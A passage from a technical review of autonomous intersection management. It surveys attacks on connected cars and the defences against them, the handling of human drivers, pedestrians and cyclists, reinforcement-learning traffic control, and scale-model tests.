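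A program on the second car uses the received command to predict what the sensors should measure next. The prediction is never exact, because the sensors are noisy and the program's model of the other car is approximate. The program therefore calculates upper and lower limits on the error these imperfections could cause, and tightens them with each new measurement. If the lower limit rises above the upper one, these imperfections cannot explain the mismatch, and the program raises an alarm.

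In the simulation, the cars started 40 and 50 metres from the intersection, travelling at 8 and 10 metres per second. The attack began after half a second and led to a crash at 4.8 seconds. The program raised a steady alarm at 0.82 seconds, leaving about four seconds to react. The group's earlier method detected the attack only at 2.73 seconds.

Keijzer and colleagues prove that the program never raises a false alarm if sensor noise and modelling errors stay within known limits. They also prove that it detects any attack that is large enough and lasts long enough. Smaller or shorter attacks may go undetected.

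The same comparison should catch a car that signs a false message with its own valid key. But the cars need to measure each other's movements around a corner, using either roadside equipment or sideways-facing sensors with a clear view.

### Errors too small to trigger an alarm

An attacker may corrupt the measurements themselves. In Ghafouri and Koutsoukos (2016), in *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*, a central supervisor decides which speeds each car may use, and the attacker alters the position measurements on their way to it. A detector keeps a running total of suspicious differences:

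C(k) = max(0, C(k − 1) + r(k) − b)

Here r(k) is the distance between the position in report k and the nearest position the car could have reached since the previous report. The allowance b covers ordinary error. The detector raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold η. The table shows an example with invented values of b = 0.5 metres and η = 2 metres.

| Unexplained distance in each report | When the alarm sounds | Accumulated error |
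|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | First report | 3 metres |
| 0.9 metres | Sixth report | 5.4 metres |
| 0.5 metres | Never | 5 metres after ten reports |

The smallest error does as much harm as the middle one because the detector compares each report with the previous one, which was already false. A lower threshold would catch the middle error sooner, but ordinary noise would then cause more false alarms.

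Ghafouri and Koutsoukos therefore designed a supervisor that keeps cars safe even if it never detects the attack. It assumes a maximum length for the attack and works out every position each car could actually be in. It then allows only speeds that are safe for all those positions.

In the paper's example, two cars on different roads can each travel at a speed of 1 or 3 units. The second car is at position 4, but the attacker reports position 5. An ordinary supervisor would let both cars continue at speed 1, which would make a collision unavoidable. The new supervisor instead has the second car travel at speed 3. This protection reduces flexibility. If an attack could last four time steps or more, the supervisor has to fix both cars' speeds at the start and keep them until the cars have crossed.

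The method also needs a correct list of the cars present at the start. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos exclude "zombie" cars, which do not exist, and real cars that an attacker has made invisible.

### Cars that take priority

A car can also cheat by driving as if it had the right of way. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models up to four cars that have no manager and choose their accelerations by predicting what the others will do. "Angelic" cars follow Japanese right-of-way rules. "Demonic" cars always act as if they had priority, "intermediate" cars start out that way but may yield, and "irrational" cars accelerate at random.

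An angelic car compares the other cars' movements with its predictions. If they don't match, it checks every possible order of priority (24 for four cars) to find the one that best explains what it observed. The car adopts the new order immediately if that order calls for the same acceleration or less, but only a quarter of the time if it would let the car accelerate harder.

This caution helps an honest car avoid a collision, but it also lets the demonic car go first. If pushing in reliably saves time, owners will have a reason to choose software that pushes in. The spot checks that VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggested would address that incentive more directly.

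The model does not cover deliberate ramming. Even a demonic car gives heavy weight to avoiding any vehicle that comes dangerously close, and an irrational car drives recklessly but does not try to hit anyone.

### Vehicles that do not exist

In a Sybil attack, one participant pretends to be many. *Evaluations of Cyberattacks on Cooperative Control of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2023) simulated a mild case with a single fake car. Like Zhang and Cassandras's design, the simulated system has a roadside coordinator that orders the cars by arrival.

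At a signal-free intersection, a fake car joined the queue and reported that it was moving very slowly. Its reports obeyed the rules for speed and spacing, so simple checks would not have exposed it. Real cars later in the crossing order had to wait for it even if they were on other roads, and after seven minutes of simulated time, traffic had built up on every road. Ahmad and colleagues blame the fixed order and the lack of any measure of how well traffic from each road is flowing. A coordinator that could change the order might let other cars go ahead of the fake one.

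The coordinator could also check whether anything is physically there. Without that check, a fake car could disrupt other designs too. In a virtual traffic light, a fake car that appeared closest to the intersection would be elected leader. Under Dresner and Stone's rule for the head of a lane, a fake car that appeared to be stopped at the line could block every real car behind it for as long as its requests kept failing.

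The study's collisions happened at a merge and a roundabout. At the merge, the fake car appeared to pass through the real car ahead of it. The real car behind had been keeping its distance from the fake one, so it hit the real car in front. At the roundabout, the attacker added a constant error to the data that one car received about another, and the two cars collided where their paths met. In a third test, also at a merge, a three-second delay in the data made one car brake hard, and the cars behind it did the same.

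These cars relied entirely on the coordinator's data. A forward-facing radar might well have prevented the first collision. Ahmad and colleagues tested no defences, and they assumed the coordinator itself was trustworthy.

### When the manager may be lying

A dishonest manager could give two cars plans that collide. In 2022, Kang, Yu and colleagues, in *NWADE*, proposed a defence in which cars check both the manager and one another. It works as follows:

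1. The manager collects the travel plans for a batch of arriving cars, signs them as one block and broadcasts the block to everyone. Each plan includes a description of the car, such as its make and colour. Each block also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the previous block, so the manager cannot later change an old plan without breaking the chain.
2. Every car checks the signature and the hash, and calculates whether any of the plans would cause a collision. If a check fails, the car treats the manager as compromised, finds its own way out and warns the others.
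3. Each car uses its sensors to watch its neighbours and compares their movements with their published plans. If a neighbour strays too far from its plan, the car reports it to the manager and attaches the sensor data.
4. The manager checks the report with its own sensors if it has any. Otherwise, it asks the cars around the accused one. If most of them confirm the report, it sends out evacuation plans and asks a second group to check again.
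5. If the accusation turns out to be false, the manager dismisses it and records who made it. If the manager does not answer at all, the reporting car leaves by itself and warns the others.

If such a warning concerns colliding plans, the car that receives it can check the signed block itself. If it concerns a misbehaving car that is too far away to observe, the receiver waits until the number of warnings passes a threshold before trusting it.

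Kang and colleagues simulated up to ten malicious cars, with and without a dishonest manager, in traffic of 20 to 120 vehicles a minute. With an honest manager, the system detected every car that departed from its plan. When the manager worked with the attackers, the detection rate was above 80 per cent. Kang and colleagues ran only ten rounds for each attack setting, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent.

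False claims that the manager had issued colliding plans never caused an evacuation, because the cars could check the plans. False accusations against other cars sometimes caused one, as the table shows.

| Malicious cars | Evacuations triggered, honest manager | Evacuations triggered, dishonest manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 9% |
| 10 | 5% | 14% |

Detection took less than 360 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 miles per hour travels about eight metres. Kang and colleagues consider this fast enough for other cars to avoid the danger. But it would be too slow for the closest cars at a tightly scheduled crossing. The two cars in the earlier grid example, for instance, use the shared tile only 250 milliseconds apart. A car that close would have to rely on its own sensors, as the design allows.

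The study does not measure the largest share of malicious cars that the system can tolerate. It assumes an honest majority, so among 20 cars the attackers would need 11 to be sure of winning a vote. (Guaranteed agreement among 20 participants with unsigned messages would tolerate only six liars.) Kang and colleagues argue that such a majority is extremely unlikely. If each car has a 10 per cent chance of being both compromised and in the right place, the chance for 11 particular cars is

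0.1¹¹ = 1 in 100 billion

This calculation treats each break-in as independent, which is the weakest part of the argument. Cars of the same model run the same software, so an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to take over many at once. A Sybil attacker might not need to take over any real cars, since 11 false identities could provide the votes. Kang and colleagues' majority vote depends on identity checks, which they leave to other systems.

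### What an attacker would gain

Few people would benefit from causing a crash, which is one possible objection to all these studies. The objection is persuasive for ordinary drivers, who want to get across quickly and would be in one of the cars.

It is much weaker for attackers who are somewhere else. The car sending false data in the study by Chen and colleagues could be parked at a nearby petrol station. Chen and colleagues suggest political or financial motives, such as blocking the roads to a competitor's business. Such an attacker wants congestion, which is also the easiest effect to produce, since one false report or one fake car was enough in the simulations. An attacker who only wants to slow traffic may still cause a crash by accident, for example by making a car brake suddenly.

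Attackers have no obvious way to profit from causing a crash, which is a reason to expect deliberate crashes to be rare, but this does not limit the damage from someone who wants to cause one. A designer could reasonably accept some risk of congestion but still require that no single false message can cause a collision.

### The cost of false alarms

Attacks may be so rare that even an accurate detector is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose an intersection handles 2,000 cars an hour, day and night, and the detector wrongly flags one car in 10,000. It would raise a false alarm every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year. If one real attack happened each year, more than 99.9 per cent of alarms would be false. Operators might ignore the alarms or switch the detector off.

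False alarms can also be dangerous. In the design by Ghafouri and Koutsoukos, an alarm transfers control of the cars to human drivers or a fail-safe controller. Under NWADE, a car that no longer trusts the manager pulls over or looks for its own way out. If several cars do this at once, they lose the schedule that was keeping them apart. An attacker who can trigger the alarm can therefore use the defence to stop traffic, and perhaps cause the collisions it was meant to prevent.

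Requiring several independent signs of an attack would reduce false alarms but delay the response. The response could instead depend on how strong the evidence is. After a single doubtful report, the manager could stop granting new reservations for a few seconds while the cars already inside finish crossing. If the report were false, this would delay traffic only briefly, and in Dresner and Stone's breakdown simulations the same step prevented most of the crashes. This step would not be enough if the manager itself were compromised, because the cars would then have to decide for themselves when to stop following its plans.

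## Sharing the intersection with human drivers

A person driving an ordinary car cannot follow the reservation protocol. The car sends no Request, so the manager is not told when it will arrive or which way it will turn. The driver cannot receive a Confirm, and could not follow one precisely anyway. In the earlier grid example, two cars use the same tile a quarter of a second apart, and most people take longer than that to react to a brake light. The manager has to predict what the driver will do, and drivers sometimes change lanes at the last moment or run a red light.

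A manager that admitted only cars with reservations would be safe, but it would keep human drivers waiting forever.

### Traffic lights for people

Dresner and Stone solved this by keeping the traffic lights. Under their policy, FCFS-Light (for "first come, first served"), human drivers obey the lights as they do today, while automated cars still send Requests. The manager knows the timing of the lights, so it can work out what colour a car will face on arrival:

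- If the light will be green, the manager confirms the Request.
- If it will be yellow, the manager rejects the Request.
- If it will be red, the manager simulates the car's path and confirms only if every tile is free.

A tile is not free if another car has reserved it, or if any car with a green or yellow light could use it. The manager cannot detect where the human drivers are, so it treats every place one could be as occupied. The yellow light has to last long enough for a car that has just entered to clear the intersection before the manager releases the tiles that car could use. These rules protect everyone as long as human drivers obey the lights.

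Dresner and Stone tested two light patterns. In the first, all the lanes from one direction get a green light together. This blocks so many tiles that an automated car facing a red light can only turn right. In the second, one lane at a time gets a green light. This leaves most of the intersection open to automated cars, but with twelve approach lanes, a human driver may have to wait for the other eleven lanes to get a green light first.

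When humans drove half the cars under the first pattern, automated cars had slightly shorter delays than human drivers, who waited no longer than at ordinary lights. When humans drove 5 per cent of the cars under the second pattern, average delay was much lower. But human drivers waited far longer than average, and in light traffic they would have been better off with ordinary lights. Dresner and Stone thought the gain to the other 95 per cent outweighed the harm to human drivers.

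They concluded that delay would fall at every stage as automated cars replaced human drivers. Sharon and Stone were less optimistic in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* (2017). They attributed the mild improvement when at least 10 per cent of drivers are human to automated cars turning right on red. Human drivers in the United States can usually turn right on red too, so the advantage over ordinary lights may disappear entirely. FCFS-Light therefore needs more than about 90 per cent of cars to be automated before it clearly outperforms ordinary lights.

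Queues help to explain why a few human drivers matter so much. An automated car cannot cross on red if it is stuck behind a person who has to wait for green. If a share h of drivers are human, the chance that none of the k cars ahead has a human driver is

(1 − h)ᵏ

| Human drivers | Clear with 5 cars ahead | Clear with 10 cars ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
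| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

### Reservations for partly automated cars

A partly automated car can also make a reservation. *Autonomous Intersection Management for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, by Au, Zhang and Stone, describes SemiAIM, which accepts requests from cars that have a radio but still need a driver to steer. The driver presses a button to request a reservation, waits for an "okay" light, and presses a button again to hand over control. The second press ensures that the car never surprises the driver by acting on its own.

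Cars with less precise control have to reserve more space.

| Equipment | What the car reserves |
|---|---|
| Radio only | The whole row of tiles it will cross, for long enough to allow for different speeds |
| Radio and cruise control | A path at constant speed |
| Radio and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead | A place behind another automated or partly automated car going the same way |

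If the manager refuses, the car tries a less demanding kind of request or, as a last resort, stops and obeys the traffic lights.

In simulations with 360 cars an hour in each lane, average delay was 39.9 seconds when every car had a human driver without this equipment. It fell to 22.4 seconds when every car was partly automated, a reduction of 44 per cent (the paper reports 46). At shares below 40 per cent of traffic, partly automated cars reduced delay about as much as fully automated ones. At higher shares, fully automated cars reduced it more, and delay approached zero when every car was fully automated.

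SemiAIM's advantage over traffic lights shrinks as more people drive without the equipment, but there is no clear point at which it disappears. The results depend on how well drivers steer. Au and colleagues found little difference between the three kinds of equipment, which they attribute to the skill of their simulated drivers. Less accurate drivers would need larger reservations.

### Detecting cars that send no messages

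FCFS-Light blocks the tiles in front of a green light even when nobody is coming. Sharon and Stone's design, H-AIM ("hybrid autonomous intersection management"), uses cameras, radar or wire loops under the road to detect approaching cars. H-AIM blocks those tiles only if a human driver is in the lane or on the path leading from it.

The sensors count cars but cannot tell which ones have human drivers. The manager therefore compares v, the number of cars detected in a lane, with r, the number of different cars that have requested reservations from it. If

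v > r

at least one car has sent nothing, and the manager assumes that a person is driving it. A lost Request makes an automated car look human-driven, which costs time but is safe.

Sharon and Stone say that the rule can never mistake a human driver for an automated car, but this is true only if the sensors have counted every car that sends a request. Suppose they detect one human-driven car while an automated car sends a Request from beyond their range. The number of detected cars (v) and the number of requests (r) are both 1, so the manager concludes that there is no human driver and may send another car across that person's path. A Sybil attacker could cause the same error with one fake request. The manager could avoid this error by matching each request to a particular detected car. The rule also depends on human drivers staying in lane once they are within range of the sensors.

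H-AIM reduced delay for automated cars even when they were only 1 per cent of traffic. It did little to reduce congestion until they made up more than 10 per cent of traffic. The table shows how many cars crossed in an hour when 750 an hour were trying to use each of twelve lanes.

| Automated cars | One permitted direction per lane | More flexible lanes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,314 | 6,417 |
| 1% | 5,315 | 6,429 |
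| 10% | 5,378 | 6,520 |
| 50% | 5,718 | 7,004 |

Automating half of the cars raised the total by 8 or 9 per cent. Letting cars go in more than one direction from some lanes raised it by 21 per cent with no automated cars, so a city that wanted less congestion soon could start by repainting its lane arrows.

The manager also has to know in advance when the lights will change, which is difficult if the lights adjust to traffic. In *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles*, Parks-Young and Sharon (2022) extend H-AIM to such lights by calculating safe limits on their timing.

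### A driver who follows a reservation

*Mitigating the Effects of Cyber Attacks and Human Control* (Bentjen, 2018), a master's thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes an intersection without traffic lights where every car has a radio and crosses by reservation, but the driver can keep control all the way across. *Persistent Human Control in a Reservation-Based Autonomous Intersection Protocol* (Bentjen, Graham and Nykl, 2018) explains how the driver knows what to do.

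The car's Request tells the manager that a person is driving, so that the manager can reserve a larger safety buffer. An indicator turns yellow when the car comes within range, green when it has a reservation, and red if it gets within 25 metres of the intersection without one. The display shows the current time, the reserved arrival time, the car's speed and a goal speed. At a steady pace, the goal speed is

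v = d / (tₐ − t)

where d is the distance to the intersection, tₐ the arrival time and t the current time. The car updates this continually. A green box projected in the driver's line of sight floats above a line if the driver should speed up and below it if they should slow down. A similar display guides the steering, and the box turns red if the driver is far off.

In one example, the car is travelling at 8.01 metres per second and its target speed is 8.42. If the intersection were 50 metres away, a driver who ignored this difference would arrive 0.3 seconds late, which would be enough to cause a collision in the grid example.

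Bentjen and colleagues conclude that human control is feasible, but they tested the displays only as a proof of concept, without human subjects. Their simulated messages arrived instantly and were never lost, and the automated cars travelled at only 8 metres per second (18 miles per hour). The thesis more cautiously calls human control a possibility that needs further research. The main unknown is how accurately ordinary people can follow the display while watching the road, because this determines how much extra space they need.

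### Training automated cars to direct traffic

Another approach leaves ordinary cars unchanged and uses automated ones to control them. An automated car that stops at the line holds back the cars behind it, much as a red light would. Researchers train the automated cars by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score, called the reward.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles*, trained automated cars in simulations of four real intersections in Colorado Springs. Once a second, each automated car within 30 metres of the intersection chooses Stop or Go based on the queues and waiting times in each direction and on which parts of the intersection are occupied. The reward for Go is w, the average wait in the car's own direction divided by 200 seconds, and the reward for Stop is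 −w, with 1 subtracted if the car's path conflicts with another vehicle's.

This reward can favour going despite a conflict. Doing so scores w − 1 and stopping scores −w, so going scores higher once w exceeds 0.5, which is an average wait of 100 seconds. Training also considers later rewards, which could change the balance. The reward alone therefore cannot ensure safety, so a fixed rule overrides Go when there is conflicting traffic in the intersection and picks one car when several on conflicting paths try to enter. Without this rule, none of the three training methods that Wang and colleagues tried reduced waiting times.

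The table shows how much average waiting time fell compared with the city's traffic lights. A minus sign means that waits were longer.

| Automated cars | Intersection I | Intersection II | Intersection III | Intersection IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −15% | 42% | −41% | −16% |
| 60% | 0% | 49% | −3% | 8% |
| 70% | 26% | 49% | 3% | 10% |
| 80% | 33% | 52% | 13% | 44% |
| 100% | 42% | 53% | 22% | 67% |

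The learned method beat the traffic lights at all four intersections only when at least 70 per cent of cars were automated. Wang and colleagues also report that automating 5 per cent of cars was enough to prevent a jam at 700 vehicles an hour, whereas human drivers without lights jammed at 200. This gain over human drivers is less impressive given that the four-way stop simulated by VanMiddlesworth and colleagues handled more than 1,200 vehicles an hour with fewer lanes, because the drivers took turns.

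Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar method to a network of 14 intersections in the same city. Automated cars controlled some of the intersections, and the rest kept their traffic lights. With lights at all 14 intersections, the average wait was 6.17 seconds.

| Automated cars | 6 intersections without lights | 8 without lights | 10 without lights |
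|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.43 s | 5.74 s | 5.94 s |
| 50% | 7.92 s | 6.11 s | 7.02 s |
| 70% | 7.85 s | 5.60 s | 6.23 s |
| 80% | 6.31 s | 5.09 s | 5.95 s |

The best result was a reduction of 17.5 per cent, which the paper rounds to 20. But more automated cars did not always help, and the choice of intersections mattered at least as much. When half the cars were automated, removing the lights at six intersections raised the average wait at one of them from about 3 seconds to more than 17. Liu and colleagues suggest that the road layout, drivers' routes and a poor choice of intersections may explain such results.

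Neither study counted collisions. Wang and colleagues counted decisions to enter the intersection from conflicting directions, which made up about 6 per cent of decisions when 60 per cent of cars were automated and less than 3 per cent when all were. They relied on the simulator's built-in collision avoidance, so their results do not show whether the method is safe.

Two papers from 2026 measure collisions directly. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* reports no collisions for its new method, and 35 and 31 for two competing methods. The success rates imply 100 runs per method, so the new method's true collision rate could still be as high as 3 per cent of runs. *IntNet* reports the percentage of runs in which at least one automated car collided. This measure counts a five-car pile-up the same as a single bump and leaves out crashes between two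 human drivers. Its tests on highways and merging lanes included human drivers, but its intersection test did not.

Simulated human drivers are also more predictable than real ones. Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and *IntNet* all use the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration according to the traffic around it. Real people might learn that automated cars always give way, and start pulling out in front of them. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) finds that few methods model this kind of adaptation and that no large datasets track it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a simpler problem, that drivers could change lanes to pass the car holding them back.

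### What room for people costs

Even a few human drivers greatly reduce an intersection's capacity. Dresner and Stone ran their breakdown tests near capacity, and they had to cut traffic to a third when 5 per cent of cars had human drivers, which implies that capacity fell by about two-thirds. The effect is milder on ordinary roads, where *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) found that automated cars added relatively little capacity while they shared the road with human drivers.

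The extra room also limits the damage when something goes wrong. In the grid example, each car covers a tile for half a second and the manager leaves another 0.2 seconds before the next car, so a tile can serve about 5,100 cars an hour. With a gap of two seconds, the following distance of Dresner and Stone's simulated human drivers, it can serve only 1,440. But if a car breaks down just as it should be leaving the tile, the short gap puts the next car four metres away, too close to avoid it. With the long gap, the next car is 40 metres away and needs only 25 metres to stop if it brakes immediately. This may partly explain why Dresner and Stone's breakdown tests with human drivers had fewer crashes.

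A city could keep some of this slack even when no human drivers remain. This would reduce capacity, which the city might not need outside rush hour, but it would make a single breakdown less likely to cause a pile-up.

### Waiting, separating or mixing

One case for waiting until all cars are automated is that the protocol stays simple, the proofs apply, and a city would gain little from starting earlier with FCFS-Light. But Liu, Hsieh and Kumar (2018), in *Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that traffic must pass through every proportion of human drivers before it becomes fully automated, "if ever". Sharon and Stone cite a forecast that automated cars will not reach 90 per cent before 2045. Bentjen and colleagues cite a survey in which 48 per cent of people said they would never buy a fully self-driving car. Robotaxis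 already share intersections with human drivers.

Reserving lanes for automated cars would stop them from getting stuck behind human drivers at red lights. Sharon and Stone leave this idea to future work, and Au and colleagues mention it only in passing. Its value would depend on the share of cars that are automated. If they made up 10 per cent of traffic and had one lane in three, the other two lanes would each have to carry 35 per cent more cars. Traffic would be spread evenly across the lanes only if a third of cars were automated. Cars from the reserved lane would still have to cross the paths of human drivers inside the intersection.

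Designing for a mix of human and automated drivers from the start seems better, because the mix is likely to last for decades and perhaps forever. H-AIM and SemiAIM both bring some benefit early on, and both keep ordinary lights as a fallback. But the early gains are modest, so a city with few automated cars has little reason to accept much extra risk for them.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Even if every vehicle were automated, pedestrians and cyclists would still need to cross, but the main reservation designs either address them briefly or exclude them. Dresner and Stone propose that they use ordinary push-button signals, which would notify the manager that someone is waiting and give them enough time to cross, but they simulated no pedestrians or cyclists. Bentjen and colleagues explicitly exclude pedestrians, cyclists and animals. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale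 Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) does cite a study by Poudel and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to manage pedestrians and vehicles together.

Leaving them out makes the reported delays look much better. A road with three lanes in each direction is about 21 metres wide, and someone walking at 1.2 metres per second needs 17.5 seconds to cross it. If all traffic stopped for that long once a minute, the average delay to cars arriving at random would be at least

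17.5² / (2 × 60) = 2.6 seconds

This is about seven times the 0.35 seconds that Dresner and Stone reported in heavy traffic, and it does not include the time needed to clear the queue.

Cyclists would often share the lights with cars but take longer to get across. At five metres per second, a cyclist needs 4.2 seconds to cover 21 metres, but the yellow light in Sharon and Stone's tests lasted three seconds, so the manager could release tiles that the cyclist was still using. Under H-AIM, if the sensors missed a bicycle, the manager could also treat the lane as empty and send a car across the path of a cyclist who had a green light.

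## Tests with scale models and real vehicles

Very few intersection protocols have controlled a physical vehicle. Khayatian's 2021 Arizona State University dissertation, *Safe and Robust Cooperative Algorithm for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, lists more than forty studies that used simulators, six that built scale models and two that combined a real car with simulated traffic. The physical tests have been small, but they have exposed errors that most simulations leave out.

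### Allowing for delay

Some central managers send each car a target speed, which the car adopts as soon as the command arrives. The manager cannot predict exactly when the command will arrive. If a command to speed up from 1 to 3 metres per second arrives 0.15 seconds late, the car ends up 0.3 metres behind its planned position.

Andert (2017), in *Crossroads*, compared two remedies. The first is a safety buffer enlarged to cover the longest delay. The second tells the car when to act on the command:

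t(act) = t(sent) + D

Here t(sent) is the time the car stamped on its request, and D is the longest round trip, including the manager's computing time. The car keeps its old speed until t(act), so the manager knows where the car will be when it changes speed, however quickly the reply arrived.

Andert tested commands with and without time stamps on one-tenth-scale radio-controlled cars. The cars were 57 centimetres long and drove at up to 3 metres per second towards a crossing 1.2 metres square, sending their requests from 3 metres away. When four cars sent requests at once, the longest delay in ten trials was 135 milliseconds. Andert allowed another 15 milliseconds for the radio, giving a worst-case delay, D, of 150 milliseconds. A car at top speed travels 0.45 metres in that time, so without time stamps the buffer had to be that much longer, about four-fifths of a car's length. Time-stamped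 commands avoided this but needed synchronised clocks. The clocks agreed to within a millisecond, in which a car at top speed travels 3 millimetres.

Across ten traffic patterns, each repeated ten times, time-stamped commands always reduced the average wait. Cars waited 1.24 times as long with the larger buffer as with time-stamped commands in the heaviest traffic, and 1.08 times as long in the lightest. Time-stamping therefore cut the wait by 7 to 19 per cent, although the abstract gives 24. The thesis is also inconsistent about simulated throughput. Its results chapter reports an average gain of 36 per cent over the buffered design and a maximum of 62, but the abstract gives 62 as the average.

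Earlier tests had been too slow to show the problem. Andert points to a scale model whose cars drove at 0.5 metres per second. At that speed, a car travels only 7.5 centimetres during a delay of 150 milliseconds.

The value of D was hard to establish. When Khayatian measured the round trip with four similar cars, the longest took 1,800 milliseconds, twelve times Andert's limit. At 3.5 metres per second, that delay would have required a buffer of 6.3 metres, more than ten car lengths. The longest delay in ten trials is a poor guide to the longest possible delay. But underestimating D need not cause a crash, as long as a car discards late replies, asks again, and stops before the intersection if no valid reply arrives.

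### Cars that do not behave as predicted

Khayatian also found that time-stamped commands could still lead to collisions. The manager predicts a car's arrival from a mathematical model of how quickly it changes speed, and real cars differ from the model. In one test, Khayatian altered the car's control settings by up to 10 per cent and disturbed its motor. The car entered the intersection 0.54 metres out of place, almost its own length. The command gave the car a speed to hold but did not require it to make up lost distance.

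Khayatian's solution was to send each car an arrival time and an arrival speed, and let it plan the approach itself. The car calculates where it should be at every moment:

x(t) = x₀ + v₀t + Bt²/2 + At³/6

where x₀ and v₀ are its position and speed when the reply arrives. It chooses A and B so that it reaches the intersection at the right time and speed, and then keeps correcting its position to match the plan. In tests repeated 50 times, this reduced the average position error by a factor of 18.

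The method also tolerates delayed replies. Suppose a car 15 metres away, moving at 3 metres per second, must arrive in 4 seconds at 2.5 metres per second. Its speed peaks at about 4.3 metres per second if the reply is immediate and 4.8 if the reply takes 1.35 seconds, but it arrives on time in both cases. Before sending the instruction, the manager checks that even the later plan would stay within the car's limits.

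### Checking where the cars are

A car can follow such a plan only if it is working properly and willing to cooperate. Dedinsky (2019), in *R2IM*, another Arizona State thesis, adds a surveillance system to the manager, using sensors such as cameras and radar. The manager estimates each car's position as a weighted average:

position = (1 − α) × reported position + α × detected position

where α is the probability that the detection is correct. The design addresses three problems: large controller errors, a single rogue car, and Sybil attacks.

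To allow for controller error, the manager lets a car be up to 15 metres from its planned position while it is changing speed, and much less once its speed has settled. A car outside these limits counts as rogue, whether it has broken down or is disobeying deliberately. The manager then orders the other cars to stop until the rogue has left.

This works only if the cars are far enough apart. Suppose that car 1 is due to cross before car 2. When car 1 reaches the last point at which it can stop, car 2 must be at least this far from the intersection:

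gap = v_max × ((s + w) / v₁ + d)

where v_max is the top speed, s is car 1's stopping distance, w is the width of the intersection, v₁ is car 1's speed and d is the time needed to detect a rogue. If car 2 suddenly accelerates before that moment, car 1 can stop. If it accelerates afterwards, car 1 will be across before car 2 arrives. The table uses Dedinsky's simulated values of 20 metres per second for v_max, 25 metres for s and 12 metres for w, and leaves out the detection time.

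| Speed of car 1 | Minimum gap for car 2 |
|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 41 m |
| 10 m/s | 74 m |
| 5 m/s | 148 m |

Dedinsky ran a million simulations with two cars. Under Khayatian's earlier manager, which relies on the cars' reports, 15.9 per cent of runs ended in a crash when the first car slowed down unexpectedly, and 3.8 per cent when the second car sped up. The new manager had no crashes. But the simulated surveillance never missed a car, so the result is little evidence of how the manager would perform when fog or a truck obscures a camera's view.

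To defend against a Sybil attack, the manager checks whether a car is physically present at the location given in a request. If no car is there, the manager deletes the record, blocks the sender's radio address and warns the other cars to proceed with caution. The simulation by Ahmad and colleagues lacked this check, and a single fake car held up every road. Dedinsky reports no test results for this defense. An attacker who can invent cars can probably invent radio addresses too, and each new address would trigger another warning. The manager would also block a real car that the sensors had missed.

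The large gaps reduce the number of cars that can get through. In Dedinsky's simulations, the flow out of the intersection levelled off at about 180 cars an hour per lane, compared with 720 under the earlier manager. The guarantee in the thesis also covers only one rogue car at a time.

Khayatian tried a later version on two scale cars, using a motion-capture system for surveillance. Fifty times a second, the manager broadcast whether there was an emergency. In an emergency, a car that could still stop before the intersection did so, and one that had gone too far continued. A car that stopped receiving the broadcasts treated the loss as an emergency and braked. Khayatian made the second car accelerate without permission and repeated the test, introducing the fault a tenth of a second later each time. The cars always stayed more than half a metre apart.

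Khayatian tested sudden stops only in simulation, and relied on a proof for cars that turn the wrong way. The simulator introduced 500 random faults, of which 110 could have caused an accident, but none did. Above about 180 cars an hour per lane, ordinary traffic lights let more cars through than this manager did. Khayatian considers the lower traffic flow acceptable for the sake of safety, though a city might reasonably prefer to keep its lights.

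### A virtual traffic light on real radios

In *Virtual Traffic Lights*, Zhang, Schmutz and colleagues (2018) built a working version of the leader-based design using radios made for road vehicles. A tablet in each car ran the leader election and showed the driver a red or green light.

They first tested the radio between two cars parked on perpendicular streets in Pittsburgh, with houses and trees in the way. One car sent ten messages a second. At 300 feet (91 metres) from the intersection, the average gap between received messages was about a second. At 250 feet and closer, it was about 100 milliseconds, so nearly every message got through.

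However, averages can hide the failures that matter most. If a car sent 1,000 messages and ten in a row were lost, the average gap would rise only from 100 to 101 milliseconds. During that one-second silence, a car at 25 miles per hour would travel 11 metres.

In the driving test, two cars circled an empty car park in opposite directions at 10 miles per hour, treating its four corners as intersections. Each drove five laps with stop signs and five with the virtual light.

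| Car | Stop signs | Virtual traffic light | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513 s | 398 s | 22.4% |
| 2 | 545 s | 418 s | 23.3% |

The election evidently worked well enough to save time, but the conditions were easy. The car park had no houses to block the radio, as there were in the first test, and with only two cars the election had little chance to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often both cars acted as leader, or what happened if a leader's radio failed.

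### Four cars in Bologna

The demonstration that Farina and colleagues described in June 2026 ran for longer. Four one-tenth-scale cars drove around a figure-eight track, and a laptop directed their crossings at its centre. Two cars always went straight, one turned left and one turned right. They navigated on their own with laser scanners and communicated over ITS-G5, the European short-range radio standard for vehicles. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, each car had about two seconds to agree on a slot before leaving the 2-metre negotiation zone.

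The cars drove for more than an hour without a collision, until their batteries ran out. Farina and colleagues describe the connection as stable and the timing as consistent, but they give no figures for delay, lost messages or waiting time. They did not deliberately introduce any faults. If each car crossed four times a minute (a guess based on the size of the track), the cars made about 960 crossings in the hour. By the three-over-n rule, a true rate as high as one collision in 320 crossings would still be compatible with that record.

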